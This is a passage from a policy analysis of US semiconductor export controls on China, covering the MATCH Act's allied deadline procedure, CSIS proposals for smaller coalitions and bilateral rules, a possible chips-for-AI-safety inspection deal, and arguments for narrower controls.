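The 18-month limit on the Blackwell ban makes it partly a bargaining tool again. If the ban began in December 2026, it would end around June 2028, seven months before Trump leaves office. Beijing could postpone its best offer until then. The provision on remote access leaves even more room for bargaining, because a law can require a licence without requiring Commerce to refuse it. A president could keep the requirement and still promise Beijing generous approvals.

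Congress is also slow and works in public. Chinese toolmakers and chipmakers have known since at least April that lawmakers wanted tighter equipment rules. Fixed technical limits can go out of date too. Under the Senate's AI OVERWATCH bill, Commerce could not change its definitions of the covered chips until two years after submitting the AI strategy. That would restrain an administration more if it wanted to loosen the rules than if it wanted to tighten them, since BIS could still control other chips under its general powers.

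### A deadline for allies

The MATCH Act comes closest to combining quick action with allied agreement. Washington would negotiate for a fixed time and then act alone against any ally that had not joined. The April text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the procedure:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies identify the most important chipmaking equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They repeat the review every year for five years.
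2. From the start, diplomats ask the countries that make such equipment to restrict its sale to all of China, and to restrict both supplies and servicing for the listed factories.
3. By day 240, the agencies either certify to Congress that every supplier country has matching controls or name those that do not. Commerce then extends American controls to exports from the named countries.
4. Commerce can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allied governments are already taking verifiable steps.
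5. If an ally adopts matching controls later, Washington may lift its own. If the ally then weakens them, Washington must restore its controls within 60 days.

The bill originally allowed 150 days. Even 240 days would have been too few in 2022–23, when Japan's equipment rules took effect 289 days after the American rule and the Dutch rules 329 days after it. With the extension, Japan would have met the deadline, but the Netherlands would still have missed it.

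The long deadline also recreates the stockpiling problem. Commerce could also wait until day 240 to restrict the newly identified American equipment, so Chinese factories might have eight months to buy it, or ten with an extension. Under the bill, officials must report the steps they have taken to prevent stockpiling only if Commerce asks for more time. Congress could require those steps from the first day.

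Roll Call reported that the Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, and that American companies warned it would harm diplomacy. The bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, says he wants the allies to "move in lockstep", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). A deadline backed by American jurisdiction may get them to do so, but it may also cause resentment, as Reagan's pipeline sanctions did in 1982.

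### Smaller groups of allies

CSIS prefers to speed up agreement by requiring fewer governments to agree. In 2024 the United States and its partners began adopting controls without Russia, in what CSIS calls the "Wassenaar Minus One" group. CSIS would go further and let different groups decide on different technologies. For example, Japan and the Netherlands matter most for equipment, and South Korea for high-bandwidth memory. Wolf and Weinstein's proposed allied regime would serve a similar purpose.

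Even a small group can be slow to agree. The three governments in the equipment talks that began in 2021 needed two years to reach an understanding. Leaving Russia out prevents a hostile veto, but an ally may still resist controls because it fears losing its Chinese customers. Allies also need to trust the United States to keep its side of a shared control, and a declared list or a law could help show that it will.

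### Regular updates or one broad rule

Even a rule that allies agreed on would go out of date. Gregory Allen wants quick, simple and frequent updates, which would close loopholes before buyers could make much use of them. The MATCH Act would write annual reviews into law.

A known date for updating the rules helps buyers prepare and gives MOFCOM time to plan a response. Washington could limit buyers' preparation by announcing the date but not the changes. A routine revision might also look less like a broken promise than the Affiliates Rule did, though Beijing would probably still complain unless a truce explicitly allowed such revisions.

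The alternative is a broad rule that needs fewer revisions. If the United States and its allies banned sales of a machine to all of China, a factory could not evade the ban by changing its name or relabelling a 17-nanometre process as 18.5. Such a ban would also stop sales of the machine for making ordinary older chips, which is why allies and equipment makers resist it.

As a compromise, the April version of the MATCH Act would reserve countrywide bans for "chokepoint" equipment and put tighter restrictions on particular factories that make advanced chips. Components such as deep ultraviolet light sources are candidates for the countrywide list. Each year the agencies would consider whether China already made comparable machines in large numbers, so the list could shrink as Chinese toolmakers caught up.

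### Rules between Washington and Beijing

CSIS also wants the United States and China to negotiate over how they use export controls, as well as over particular chips and minerals. Possible topics include the standards for restricting a product, the listing and delisting of companies, checks on end users, and each country's authority over goods made abroad. After Geneva and Madrid, and again in November 2026, each government accused the other of breaking a promise that was not in any published text. Written rules would at least record what each had promised.

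The cases suggest some rules, though CSIS does not draft them. The American and Chinese governments could publish their reasons for listing a company and set a deadline for deciding its appeal. Washington would probably have to stop requiring a unanimous vote to remove a company from its list. The two governments could also agree on how much domestic content a foreign product must contain before a country's export controls apply to it. The American threshold can be zero, and China's suspended rule sets it at 0.1 percent.

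Washington would give up a lot with a higher threshold. The December 2024 rule covered foreign chipmaking machines because nearly all of them contain a chip made with American tools. China would give up its claim over foreign magnets and motors, but it has not yet put that claim into practice.

Advance notice of new controls would be a cheaper concession. In the previous section's illustration, a chipmaker that doubles its purchases gets 10 extra machines in a month, at a security cost of $500 million. Thirty days' notice would therefore be worth giving if it reduced the risk of $20 billion in retaliation by more than 2.5 percentage points.

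Either government could formally follow such rules and still put pressure on the other. MOFCOM can slow licences without announcing anything, and BIS can send private letters. An agreement would need to cover both practices to be much use. CSIS admits the talks "may be arduous and frustrating" but thinks the arms race will almost certainly continue without them.

### Chips in exchange for AI safety

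Chip access could also become part of an agreement on AI safety. The United States would license better chips to approved Chinese data centres. In return, China might bar military work on those chips, require safety tests before very large training runs and let inspectors verify compliance. This would be easier to defend than trading chips for soybean purchases, because China would be changing the behaviour that the controls are meant to address.

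The published outcomes of the September 2026 summit do not link the new AI dialogue to chips.

Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, who was using them and what they were computing. The tracking methods in the Chip Security Act could help with location, and the H200 licences already require Nvidia to report some remote users. Finding out what the chips are computing is much harder, because an operator could switch 10,000 H200s from choosing videos for a social media app to training a powerful AI model without moving them. Inspectors would need records of the work and a way to detect falsified ones.

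Chatham House suggests supplementing hardware controls with controls on use, including limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on who can query a model and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers. It proposes that the United States and its partners apply these controls jointly, though some could serve as terms of an agreement with Beijing.

China may not want American chips enough to accept inspections. It withheld approval for large-scale imports of the H200 even when Washington was willing to sell. Inspectors could also learn a great deal about Chinese companies and the state agencies they serve. A developer could do the forbidden work on Huawei's chips, so an agreement that didn't cover Chinese hardware would leave a large gap. The proposed Blackwell ban would prevent Washington from making its most attractive offer for 18 months. The two governments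 could start with a few data centres and H200s, where a failed inspection would do less damage, but a trial that small might not be worth much to Beijing.

### Controlling less

Some critics would rather have fewer controls than better procedures for making them. CSIS calls for "self-restraint," in which Washington would keep targeted controls that protect military advantages, such as those that stop Iran from rebuilding its weapons, and drop those meant for economic pressure. Officials could then concentrate on the remaining controls, and foreign companies would have less reason to design American parts out of their products. Licensing is already slow, with a third of the companies in CSIS's March 2026 survey reporting waits of more than 300 days. Just Security suggests that Congress could fund faster reviews by allowing ordinary processing fees, which would differ from the share of sales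 that Trump demanded from Nvidia.

Chatham House argues that better algorithms make hardware controls less valuable, which would also be a reason to narrow them. But it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and a company with efficient methods can do even more with additional chips.

Narrow controls can also be easy to evade, as Nvidia showed with the A800. Washington could reduce that risk by keeping broad bans on the few products that it and its allies dominate and dropping weaker controls on other products. Loosening every threshold a little instead would leave companies just as many limits to design around.
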